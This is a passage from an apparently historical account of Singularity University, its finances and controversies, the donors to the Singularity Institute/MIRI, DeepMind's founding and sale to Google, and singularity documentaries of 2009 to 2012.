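Nikola Danaylov, who ran a blog and podcast about the singularity, admired the ideas behind Singularity University but was one of the most thorough critics of its business. He gave a talk at a meeting organised by the University's Dutch supporters. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Danaylov (2015) summed up the business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". Diamandis had co-written *Abundance*, a book which argued that technology would make scarce things plentiful.

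Danaylov's best example was the school's collection of lecture videos. He had heard there were hundreds, and that some faculty feared nobody would pay to attend if the videos became public. Yet Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were giving away many of their courses online. Singularity University's local volunteers could not distribute the videos, and they needed approval from headquarters to invite a speaker.

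Danaylov's comparison with Stanford is not quite fair, because a student who has watched every Stanford lecture still has to enroll to get a degree. Singularity University offered no degrees, so it had more reason to guard its lectures. His claim that the school did nothing for people who couldn't pay was also out of date, because that summer's course had been free.

Danaylov's criticism was stronger when he judged the school by its own teaching. Salim Ismail, its first executive director, had written a book about "exponential organizations", which use technology to grow much faster than ordinary ones, but Danaylov said Ismail had told him the school was not one. Danaylov also pointed out that flying people to a campus to hear lectures was an old and expensive way to teach. He said the school now asked between $250,000 and $500,000 for an event, up from about $100,000 originally. The fees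 from three to six such events would have equalled Google's yearly gift.

Danaylov calculated that the school should already have been helping 125 to 250 million people. He apparently worked backwards from a billion in the tenth year, halving the number for each earlier year. That assumes the school began with about a million people. If it had begun with 1,000, the target for the seventh year would have been about 16 million, which the school had also missed.

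Danaylov ended by guessing that the owners were preparing to sell the school, probably to Google, but Google did not buy it. Rob Nail, the chief executive, called him about a day and a half after the talk appeared online and told him that some of his points were good and some were bad, but did not say which.

### The investigation of February 2018

On 15 February 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation of the school by Sarah McBride. It described an allegation that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, allegations of discrimination and of an executive's involvement in theft, and complaints from faculty that the company cared too much about profit. It also reported that Google had stopped paying for the summer course, the school had suspended it, and 14 people had lost their jobs.

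In a later summary of the accusations, Bloomberg reported that a former student had accused a teacher of assaulting her in 2013 and that several executives had been accused of theft and fraud.

Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, published his answer two days after the investigation appeared. He objected to these points:

| Subject | The investigation | Nail's reply |
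|---|---|---|
| Google's money | The school lost its funding from Google. | Google reduced its funding for the summer course, but still supported another start-up programme at the school. |
| The 14 dismissals | They resulted from Google's decision. | The school had decided to postpone and redesign the course months before Google's decision, which left these staff without work. |
| Treatment of people | Some people suffered improper treatment at the school or when they left. | The school does not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant. |
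| Past accusations | They formed part of the school's record. | Many concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who had since left. |

Bloomberg later specified that Google had ended its support for one key programme in 2017, which is compatible with Nail's statement that Google was still paying for another. Google had promised the grant for only two years in January 2015, so it may simply have chosen not to renew it. Nail said Google was open to reconsidering once the course had been relaunched. But when the course returned, students had to pay $30,000.

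The order of events is harder to establish. Even if the school decided to postpone the course first, money could still have been a reason, because its managers knew when Google's two years of funding would end.

Nail's answer on conduct was weaker. He did not name the auditors or say what they had examined. An audit of employment practices would also be a poor test of a student's allegation. He made a general denial but did not discuss the alleged assault specifically, so his answer does not show whether it happened.

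The "predecessor organization" was legally real, since the company and the earlier nonprofit were separate bodies. But Nail had run the school since about 2011, before and after the conversion. The company also claimed the nonprofit's history as its own, giving its founding date as 2008 in a press release (Singularity University, 2019). Complaints about the early years therefore seem relevant to the company's reputation too.

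### Investors, a news website and job cuts

The investigation came out only days after the company raised $32 million from investors, in a round that the aircraft maker Boeing helped lead. This was about 21 times Google's yearly grant. The conversion made it possible to raise money this way, since a nonprofit can't sell shares. But investors usually expect their money back with a profit, which Google did not expect from a scholarship fund.

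In March 2019 the company bought Futurism, a science and technology website with a self-reported 10 million readers, together with its advertising and film studios. Singularity University said the purchase would help it reach a bigger audience and help its corporate customers present their own visions of the future. Futurism's founder, Alex Klokus, had attended the executive course in 2015. The sale did not include his other business, which made weighted blankets. Singularity University sold Futurism to Recurrent Ventures, a media company, in 2021.

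Later in 2019 Nail left after eight years in charge. The executive chairman, Erik Anderson, who was also an investor, announced the departure and a round of job cuts in an email to the faculty. In the same email, Kurzweil and Diamandis said they "remain more dedicated to Singularity than ever before". The company would not say how many jobs it was cutting, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg it was about 60. Many of those affected heard the news while working at the conference in Athens. Anderson planned to sign up more individual and corporate members.

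That year the company also gave up its NASA address and moved its headquarters from Ames to nearby Santa Clara.

The school did not always update its publicity to reflect these changes. In 2019 its website still listed a Google manager as an adviser, although Google had told Bloomberg in 2018 that she had left the advisory board.

### The outbreak at Abundance360

Abundance360 was a membership club and yearly conference that Diamandis started in 2013 for wealthy business people. By 2021 it belonged to Singularity University. That January it held a meeting in Culver City, near Los Angeles, while California was banning gatherings because its hospitals were running out of intensive-care beds. Eileen Guo investigated the meeting for *MIT Technology Review*, and The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021) reprinted her article with notes.

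The parent company had been more careful with its own events. In October 2020 it postponed an executive course planned for November because of the pandemic. On 30 November its head of content wrote to Diamandis, copying Anderson and the new chief executive, Steve Leonard, to warn that the plan for Abundance360 was "a PR crisis waiting to happen" and to propose promoting only the online version. The phrase suggests he was at least partly concerned with how the event would look, but he also pointed out that Los Angeles County had banned almost all gatherings.

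The organisers had reduced the number of paying guests from 127 to 16, then raised it to between 30 and 33. Each paid $30,000 for a year's membership, or between $900,000 and $990,000 in total. With speakers and staff, at least 84 people were in the building from 24 to 26 January. Everyone took a test each day, but a person can carry the virus for several days before a test detects it, and the organisers did not ask guests to isolate beforehand or enforce mask-wearing. The first positive result came on 28 January, after most of the guests had flown home.

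Diamandis wrote that 24 people had caught COVID-19, although the groups he listed added up to 21. Guo counted 32. When she put this figure to him, he said it was probably too low if it included family members. Becker's Hospital Review's *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward*, summarizing her follow-up article, reports at least 32 cases among the attendees alone. Participants were then invited to an online seminar at which a physician recommended fraudulent treatments, some of them sold by a company Diamandis had co-founded.

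Diamandis described the event as a studio broadcast with a small audience, not a conference. But it had no film permit, and the county allowed only hired audiences at broadcasts, while these guests had paid to attend. State law required that the cases be reported to the health authorities, and Diamandis admitted that nobody on his team had done so. He said that he and half his staff had been ill. The club's executive director had told employees not to inform a wider group. Diamandis told Guo, "Listen, I screwed up here," but refused to say on the record whether he had known that he was breaking the rules.

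The outbreak also tested the benefit corporation as a legal form. Directors of such a company must consider the community. The parent company's chief executive and one of its board members had a written warning eight weeks before the event, but it went ahead. Officials from the county's health department came to ask questions on 10 February, and the department would have had the same powers over any other business.

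### The company in 2026

Aaron Vaccaro has been the company's president since 2023. Its known investors include Boeing and Anderson, but as a private company it doesn't have to publish a list of shareholders, so outsiders can't easily tell who controls it. In 2022 it sold a teaching software platform to Talespin, a training company.

In August 2025 the company announced that it would offer online courses, beginning with "Exponential Primer", according to Newsfile's *Singularity University Launches Singularity Digital* (2025). Nearly ten years earlier, Danaylov had urged it to teach people who could not travel to its campus, though he had wanted the lectures to be free.

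Singularity University still runs its executive course. *April 2026 Cohort* advertises five days at a hotel in Mountain View for $15,900, excluding the room. An average group has 100 people, so one course could bring in $1.59 million at full price, slightly more than Google once gave in a year. The largest share of participants, 21 per cent, work in finance, and 13 per cent work in government.

The sample timetable has sessions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, robots, the future of food, ethics and AI policy, but no session title mentions the singularity or superintelligence. Kurzweil is not among the speakers. Singularity University still lists Nail among its experts and describes him as its former chief executive.

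### Whether customers got what they paid for

Many former participants value the courses. Some told Bloomberg that the school had taught them about new technologies and helped them think more expansively, while others called the programmes over-hyped and the culture toxic. Templeton wrote that many summer students left with a different plan for their lives. Nail took one of the courses before he ran the company and called it life-changing. Singularity University's website quotes praise from Richard Branson, the founder of the Virgin Group.

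The company also reports that, in its surveys, more than 92 per cent of participants say the executive course helped their personal or professional development, and more than 80 per cent say they could use what they learned at work. It does not say how many people answered or how long after the course it asked them. Participants who paid the $15,900 fee, or persuaded an employer to pay it, also have a reason to believe the course was worth the money.

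According to its figures, more than 70 per cent of participants said their favourite part of the week was meeting and working with the others. This supports the view of the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of transhumanism, whose *Capitalism 1, Transhumanism 0* called the school "a corporate networking and seminar operation". The Center meant this as an insult, but a useful network may be worth the fee to a manager. The finding also suggests that the faculty need not have worried so much about the videos, since people who watched them would still miss meeting the other participants.

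### Whether the school lost its soul

Singularity University's prices only partly support critics of the conversion, who say the school lost its soul when it began to chase profits. The nonprofit had always charged for the summer course and had run executive courses since 2009, and it was the company that first made the summer course free. When Google's support ended, the company had just raised $32 million and could have paid for free places for several years, but it charged students $30,000 instead.

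Its defenders can reply that a school cannot depend on one donor, and that only a business with paying customers could last. The end of Google's grant supports the first claim. The second is more doubtful, because the company sold shares and courses but still had to cut about 60 jobs within two years of the share sale. MIRI, by contrast, sold the Summit and has relied mainly on donations since.

MIRI needed far less money because it was paying for a few researchers, not a campus and a worldwide series of events. A small nonprofit might have kept a summer course for 80 people going on gifts and contest sponsorship, but it probably could not have bought a news website or opened branches on several continents. The company needed paying customers largely because it wanted to operate on that scale, and the customers who could pay most were executives who could spare a week.

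## Silicon Valley patrons and Google

The Singularity Institute, unlike Singularity University, relied on donors, and a few technology entrepreneurs supplied much of the money. The best known, Peter Thiel, also became the first large investor in DeepMind, a London AI company whose founders went to the 2010 Summit partly to meet him. Google hired Ray Kurzweil in December 2012 and bought DeepMind just over a year later. All of these people took advanced AI seriously when few others did, though it is less clear how many expected a singularity.

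### Gifts to the Institute

In April 2006 Tyler Emerson, then the Institute's executive director, told the blog Fight Aging! that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work and the Institute's aims impressed him. The blog's author thought Thiel's name would impress other rich people because Thiel had a reputation for knowing where technology was going.

Thiel backed a $400,000 matching drive for the Singularity Institute in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) gives the drive's purpose as long-term research to develop self-improving systems safely. The appeal quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) also mentions education and outreach, and thanks "matching fund donors" in the plural. Thiel gave $125,000 that year, according to the tax returns examined in *SIAI*. Other donors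 may have shared the match, or the public may have given too little to draw all of it.

The table lists the large gifts that can be dated. The last column gives each gift as a share of the Institute's income for the period.

| Period | Donor | Gift | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2005 | Peter Thiel | Matching funds, up to $100,000 | Unknown |
| 2007 | Peter Thiel | $125,000 | Unknown |
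| 2007 | Robert Zahra | $123,000 | Unknown |
| 2007 | Brian Cartmell | $75,000 | Unknown |
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 36% to 50% |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | Jed McCaleb | $525,000 in XRP | 32% |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 15% |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |

The range for 2010 is a rough estimate from the Institute's staff, who told Karnofsky that they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. If Thiel's gift fell entirely within 2010, it was about 27 per cent of the donations and Summit income on that year's tax return.

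Three years later Thiel gave the same amount, but his share fell because others gave much more. The shares for 2013–14 are percentages of about $1.66 million in donations, including $89,000 of gifts in kind. They depend on the price of XRP, the cryptocurrency McCaleb gave, which rose sharply after the day of the gift, when MIRI valued it. At the prices MIRI got when it sold the first quarter of its holding, the whole gift would have been worth about $908,000, which would raise McCaleb's share to 44 per cent and reduce Thiel's to 12.

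MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, updated in April 2026, gives longer-term totals of $1,631,447 for Tallinn, $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $773,137 for McCaleb. These totals include matching funds and any gifts made after 2015, so they can't be added to the table. Thiel's three gifts of known size come to $625,000, leaving about $1 million undated in the list. Open Philanthropy has since given nearly ten times as much as either Thiel or Tallinn.

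*SIAI* found that the Institute depended heavily on a few large donors, though its author had expected a broad base of small ones. Some of these large donors gained a say in how the Institute was run. The board changed after the theft of 2009, and a commenter on the study reported that three of its five members were now major recent donors. Board members could also check the Institute's bank accounts online at any time.

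### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

Sebastian Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, a conversation with Ferriss, he traced the company's origin to a 2009 talk by another co-founder, Shane Legg. Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and said it might threaten humanity. When an audience member asked how to stop it, Legg laughed and turned the question back on them.

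Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He and Legg wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Few investors were interested, and the closest Hassabis had come to a serious backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI had a "deeply religious aspect".

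Hassabis spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. He said researchers had tried two approaches to AGI. Some had written down rules for thinking, but he thought the brain was too subtle to describe that way. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to examining a computer's transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. His argument directly challenged Kurzweil's hopes for copying a brain.

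According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, the talk was also an "alibi". Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who helped to fund the conference. His opening slide showed DeepMind's logo, the company's first public mention. DeepMind was officially founded three months later, on 15 November.

Accounts of Hassabis's meeting with Thiel differ. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event, Mallaby said that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, which Thiel also played seriously. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his real pitch. In the *New York Times* version, retold in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), the chess conversation took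 place at a party at Thiel's home. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both Hassabis and Legg to Thiel.

Mallaby's version is probably closest to what Hassabis remembers, because Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to him, according to CFR. Hodson relied on 25 other sources, most of them anonymous, because Hassabis refused to be interviewed. But Hassabis has been telling the chess story for years, and repetition may have made his account neater than the event. The story is already listed among the subjects of his interview on DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019).

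According to Mallaby, Thiel paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Hodson gives a similar figure, reporting that the company raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million, or about $2.2 million at the time. Mallaby thought the price was absurdly low, but Hassabis had no other investor to turn to.

That makes this meeting perhaps the most important event at any Summit. It helped people who wanted to build AGI, whereas the Institute mainly hoped to make it safe. If Yudkowsky did make the introduction, he helped finance the kind of project he worried about, although Legg shared many of his fears.

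Thiel may not have been the main supporter of the DeepMind investment, even at his own firm. Shortform (2026), in a summary of Mallaby's interview with Ferriss, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's Founders Fund, with championing DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets.

By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest in the company because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. The reviewer found it bizarre to call the company too mainstream in 2012. Mallaby told the CFR audience that Thiel's partners had also kept asking what the product was. The company's location also counted against it. A third *Book Review* reports that Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia.

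Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, through his investment fund, which joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about one per cent of the company. When a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, implied that he had been an investor from the start, he replied that he had taken no part in the first round.

### Google's purchase

In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that Google co-founder Larry Page, then its chief executive, drove the purchase of DeepMind. Hassabis knew he was selling for less than the company might be worth, and told Page it might turn out to be the most important acquisition Google had ever made. But he cared more about reaching AGI sooner, and Google had the computers he needed.

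Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. In Mallaby's account, he tested Zuckerberg over dinner. After Zuckerberg had talked for an hour about how amazing AI was, Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg thought they were amazing too, and Hassabis concluded that his enthusiasm for AI meant little. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company, but he had too little computing power.

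It is unclear whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson wrote that it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. The reviewer who described Thiel's withdrawal, drawing on Mallaby's book, wrote that money had become uncomfortably tight and that Hassabis disliked the time he spent raising it. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind had enough to keep going but not enough for the computers and researchers it wanted.

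Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind range from about $500 million in *Fortune* to £400 million, or $658 million, in Mallaby's talk. Hodson's article gives $600 million and reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return. That return would turn $2.2 million into about $112 million, less than a fifth of Hodson's price for the company. So if Thiel did buy half of DeepMind in 2010, later investors must have greatly reduced his share.

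A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave control of any AGI that DeepMind created to an Ethics Board, on which all three founders reportedly sat. Hassabis and his colleagues evidently thought AGI likely enough to bargain over who would control it. The agreement is weaker evidence that Google thought so too, because Google gave up little at the time by signing away control of a machine that did not exist.

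### Page, Google and Kurzweil

Page was interested in AI long before the first Singularity Summit. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

Page spoke at the September 2008 meeting that led to Singularity University. Diamandis recalled in *Abundance* that Page told the audience hardly anyone was working on something that could change the world, and that the school should train people to change it through technology. This sounds much more like the school's billion-person assignment than Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. Google became a corporate founder of the school, and by 2010 it had given more than $250,000, according to *The New York Times*. The money for free summer places came later.

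Google staff took part in the Summits without necessarily accepting their premise. Peter Norvig disputed accelerating change in 2007 and spoke again in 2012.

As a sign that outsiders respected their work, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky in early 2011 that Google's "AGI team" had hired a friend of their community and might soon hire another. Readers of *SIAI* were surprised that Google had such a team. One guessed that the phrase meant Google Research. Moshe Looks, whom the Institute's blog had once described as a scientific adviser, had worked there since 2007. Yudkowsky also planned to attend an AGI conference that Google was hosting that August, to meet people who might one day join a Friendly AI team.

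Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012, the same month Singularity University announced it had bought the Summit. By his account, he had gone to Page that summer to discuss his book *How to Create a Mind* and ask for an investment in a company based on its ideas. Page suggested he do the work at Google, which already had the data and the computers. It was his first job at a company he had not founded.

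Google hired Ray Kurzweil not to forecast the singularity but to help computers understand language, so that a search engine could respond to the meaning of a sentence instead of matching its words. He was a plausible choice because he had spent much of his career on machines that read printed text aloud and recognised speech.

His team's best-known product was a version of Smart Reply, which came to Gmail's phone app in 2017 and offered three short answers to an email. Other Google researchers had built the first version in 2015. The newer one turned the email and a large stock of possible replies into lists of numbers, then chose the replies whose numbers best matched the email's. In 2018 the team released Talk to Books, which used a similar method to answer a question with sentences from more than 100,000 books.

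These were useful engineering, but far less ambitious than what Kurzweil had predicted for the same years. Other researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. Kurzweil's appointment brought Google much press attention, a lot of it about immortality and the singularity, though no public evidence shows whether Page wanted the publicity. Google also founded Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013.

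### Belief, or a bet on technology

Thiel spoke at the 2009 Summit as if he believed in the singularity. Myers reported that he called it the most important economic, political and technological question facing people. He connected it to the financial crisis, arguing that lenders make loans because they expect growth, so a severe credit crisis means that people were wrong about future growth. He saw a lack of new technology as the underlying problem. According to Hodson, Thiel also said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising.

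Thiel gave to the Institute because he wanted growth and thought AI might provide it, whereas its researchers wanted to make AI safe before somebody built it. Someone seeking growth could reasonably support both the Institute and DeepMind, especially since the drive he backed in 2007 had promised research towards self-improving systems.

Thiel's other gifts suggest that AI was one of several bets. In December 2010 he invited wealthy people to an event, "Breakthrough Philanthropy", and offered to match their donations to eight groups, up to $1,000 per guest for each group. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimates that about 200 people came, so he could have owed each group $200,000. The eight included the Singularity Institute, Singularity University, a group that wanted to build cities at sea and one that wanted to end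 ageing.

Fortune (2014) reported that he chose his gifts to make a point. Over two years, his foundation had also given money to 19 start-ups, including $350,000 to one that grew leather from animal cells. Charities very rarely give to businesses, and this foundation's gifts were already hard to tell from investments.

A financial motive explains the DeepMind investment well, since Thiel's side paid a small sum for a large share of a company that would probably fail but could become very valuable. It is a poor explanation for his gifts to the Institute (later MIRI), because a donor gets no shares. The Institute brought him together with Hassabis, and his profit on DeepMind may have been nearly 70 times everything he gave to MIRI. But he had started giving more than four years before that meeting, and Hassabis arranged it. Thiel also gave MIRI another $250,000 in 2013–14, after he had stopped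 putting money into DeepMind.

Belief explains Tallinn's behaviour better. He donated only after looking for a rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and failing to find one. He then told entrepreneurs in Finland that humanity would hand control of history to machines this century and would have only one chance to get the transition right. He later co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to human survival, and MIRI still lists him among its recent donors. He too put money into both AI development and work on its dangers. His fund's one per cent stake in DeepMind was worth about $6 million at the sale, several times what he has given MIRI. An investor who fears a technology may buy into it partly to have some influence over the people building it.

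McCaleb's motive is harder to judge. Nearly all the large donors who answered MIRI's survey thought its mission was very important, but MIRI did not publish their answers by name. McCaleb had also developed the system on which XRP ran, so giving XRP may have been easier for him than giving the same amount in dollars, especially if he held a lot of it.

The size of a gift is weak evidence of how strongly the giver believes in the cause. Thiel's $1.6 million over many years was a small amount for a billionaire, but the Institute could not have used much more. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they spent about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for further funding. Matching gifts are especially hard to interpret because the final sum depends on what other people give. MIRI's list also omits donors who did not wish to be recognised.

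Google had commercial reasons to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, whether or not it believed in an intelligence explosion. It could use better AI in search, and the purchase kept a rare group of researchers away from Facebook. Hassabis has held to the idea of a singularity, predicting in June 2026 that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

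Thiel has moved the other way. In a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023, he recalled that the Institute had set out to make sure AGI would be friendly. Around 2015 he noticed that its people no longer seemed to be working hard on AGI and had become much more pessimistic. In his view they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites in about 15 years. In June 2025 he told *The New York Times* that AI might be roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, which falls well short of calling it the most important question of all. That autumn he gave private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, whom he imagined as someone wanting to stop all science. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

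Thiel's complaint in 2023 is consistent with what he said in 2009, since in both years he worried that technology was moving too slowly. It may also have affected his memory of why he gave. By 2023 the Institute's leading thinker had become one of the best-known opponents of building AGI, and Thiel had reasons to play down how much he had once had in common with that thinker. The gifts do not show when he lost faith in the Institute. MIRI lists his foundation among its past contributors, which means only that the foundation has given less than $500 since the spring of 2021.

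## Films and magazine covers, 2009 to 2011

Most people who heard of the singularity in these years never attended a Summit. The best-attended Summit on record filled about 1,800 seats, while *Time* had a circulation of more than three million when it put the singularity on its cover in February 2011. In magazines and films, the public heard mostly from Kurzweil or from people arguing with him. They learned much more about his predicted dates and his hope of escaping death than about the Singularity Institute's fear that AI might kill everyone.

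### An engineers' magazine takes on immortality

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a worldwide association of electrical and electronics engineers, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette complained that science journalists had been far too credulous. He defined the singularity as an intelligence explosion, but he mainly criticized Kurzweil's belief that some people already alive would live indefinitely, perhaps by moving their minds into computers.

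Zorpette thought conscious machines were possible. He regarded the brain as a very odd computer and expected engineers to re-create its functions eventually, but he thought Kurzweil's timetable was much too short. He wrote that people who are afraid of dying need the breakthrough within about 25 years, and that is when they predict it. The suspicion is fair, though a convenient forecast can still be right. His stronger point was that scientists knew almost nothing about how a brain produces consciousness, so nobody could say how long it would take to copy one. This is a good reason to doubt uploading but a weaker one to doubt an intelligence explosion, because a machine might design better machines without being conscious.

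His contributors criticized the singularity on several grounds. John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in a passage that Andrew Sullivan's blog reproduced, and listed problems he considered more urgent, such as poverty and climate change. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. The physicist Richard Jones wrote about tiny medical robots, which, according to the summary of his article on the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk, would break the laws of physics. Robin Hanson warned that machines of merely human ability could put people out of work if they were cheap enough. The last contribution was Vinge's reply to the sceptics.

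The issue also included a guide that sorted well-known people into true believers, atheists and agnostics. Bostrom, a leading writer on human extinction, complained that it listed him as a true believer who expected the singularity within 30 years, although it correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033. He also rejected the central argument it attributed to him, that people would one day regret not having brought the singularity about sooner.

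Even this hostile issue helped to make the singularity look like Kurzweil's own idea. The blog kottke.org introduced it as an issue about "Kurzweil's idea", then described an intelligence explosion, which was Good's idea. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* listed Kurzweil among the essayists, though Zorpette did not name him as one. According to MIRI's list of talks, Zorpette also took part in Horgan's debate with Kurzweil at that year's Summit, so the Institute was willing to let its critics speak there.

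### *Transcendent Man*

The director Barry Ptolemy and his producer, Felicia Ptolemy, decided to make a documentary after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2006. They considered it the most profound book they had ever read. Felicia Ptolemy explained in *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man* that Kurzweil licensed the rights to the book and that outside investors put in money. The crew followed him for two years through more than 25 cities and interviewed over 70 other people. Kurzweil had no creative input and first saw the film two weeks before its premiere.

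Horgan later called the film a "vanity documentary" that Kurzweil had made. He seems to be wrong that Kurzweil controlled it, but the two filmmakers admired Kurzweil, so he had little to fear from them. He later toured with them to promote the film.

The film begins with Kurzweil in silhouette, talking about the loneliness of dying. He says he cannot bear the feeling and adds, "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die." Much of the rest concerns his father, a composer who died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil has kept his father's papers and music, and hopes that future machines will combine them with DNA from the grave and other people's memories to produce a replica. John Rennie, reviewing the film in Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, asked why anyone would accept such a thin copy as his father.

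Several critics appear on screen. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), remarks that Kurzweil starts from steps everybody accepts but reaches conclusions nobody accepts. The public may be slow to follow a sound argument, or small doubts may add up. Ten independent steps that are each 90 per cent likely have about a 35 per cent chance of all being right. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks Kurzweil is probably right about the direction of technology but much too optimistic about the speed.

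The film also covers AI risk. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them, and the roboticist Kevin Warwick imagines humans living under machine control. Apple TV's sales description of *Transcendent Man* mentions the fear that people may be unable to control conscious machines.

Rennie's main complaint was that nobody in the film argues with Kurzweil face to face, so viewers cannot judge who has the better case. He saw what such an exchange might have added when an audience in New York questioned Kurzweil after a screening. Asked about his mistakes, Kurzweil said he had reviewed his predictions and found about 86 per cent correct. Pressed for a wrong one, he named self-driving cars, then pointed out that Google's test cars had already covered more than 225,000 kilometres. Rennie had checked the predictions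 himself and disagreed with that figure.

Another exchange that evening is a reason for caution in using the documentary as evidence of Kurzweil's feelings. A viewer asked why being called a crackpot hurt him, as it seemed to in a scene with a radio phone-in. "The film didn't show my actual reaction," Kurzweil replied. Barry Ptolemy, who was also on stage, did not comment.

Other reviewers also noticed the film's sympathy for its subject. In *Film review*, for the trade paper *Variety*, Barker (2009) found it well made but wished it were not "so transparently on his side", and expected it to raise Kurzweil's speaking fees. A contributor to MIT Technology Review called it brilliant and disclosed that Kurzweil's son had invited him to the screening.

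*Transcendent Man* premiered in New York on 28 April 2009, and Kurzweil, Ptolemy and the radio presenter Robert Krulwich held a conversation after the screening, according to the Tribeca Festival's page for the film. Distributors praised the film but would not buy it during the financial crisis. The Ptolemys therefore hired cinemas and museums themselves in early 2011, with Kurzweil speaking at the screenings, and released the film on iTunes and cable television on 1 March.

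### Kurzweil's own film and two with other heroes

Kurzweil had much more control over *The Singularity Is Near*. The review site Moria Reviews credits him as screenwriter, co-director and one of three producers, with Anthony Waller as director. The production companies included Kurzweil's website and a company belonging to Terasem, an organisation that promotes preserving human minds in digital form. Moria Reviews gave the film two stars.

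He mixed interviews with a story about Ramona, an artificial woman played by the actress Pauley Perrette. Ramona fights an attack by self-replicating microscopic robots and seeks legal recognition as a person. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins play themselves. In the story, a machine saves people from a dangerous technology, which is nearly the opposite of the Institute's main worry.

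Kurzweil included a better range of critics in the film's interviews than viewers might expect from him. A review quoted on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, described Bill McKibben as the friendly outright opponent and the computer scientist Bill Joy as reasonable but worried. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur who doubted that the technology was possible, had already bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass for human in a conversation test by 2029. In 2008 Zorpette expected the film that summer, but it did not reach festivals until about 2010 and had its general release in January 2011.

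*Plug & Pray*, a film by the German director Jens Schanze, featured Kurzweil and the Japanese robot builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, but gave equal weight to a critic, the former MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum. Schanze and Judith Malek-Mahdavi produced it through the company Mascha Film. It premiered in Switzerland in April 2010 and opened in Germany that November. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early conversation program, and had been disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He later argued that some decisions should never belong to a computer, however well it performed. Forecasts of what people will be able to build cannot answer that objection, because it concerns what they ought to build. Weizenbaum died in 2008, two years before the film's release.

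Doug Wolens, a former lawyer turned documentary maker, produced and directed *The Singularity*, which came out in November 2012. He interviewed about 25 people, including Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Peter Norvig, Zorpette and the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta. The film was the only one of the four to treat the intelligence explosion as a separate subject. On his website, Wolens asked whether people might "engineer our own demise" and wrote that nobody could postpone such questions.

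McKibben again made the strongest impression. The reviewer for *Video Librarian*, a magazine for libraries, called him the film's true anti-Kurzweil. McKibben thought transhumanists were immature and obsessed with death, and said science fiction writers had explored the consequences best. Other speakers made the more modest objection that science and society develop too messily to follow Kurzweil's smooth curves. *IEEE Spectrum*'s reviewer found the film lively but saw little new in it, as many of the speakers had been making the same arguments at Summits since 2006.

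### The newspaper, the radio report and the cover

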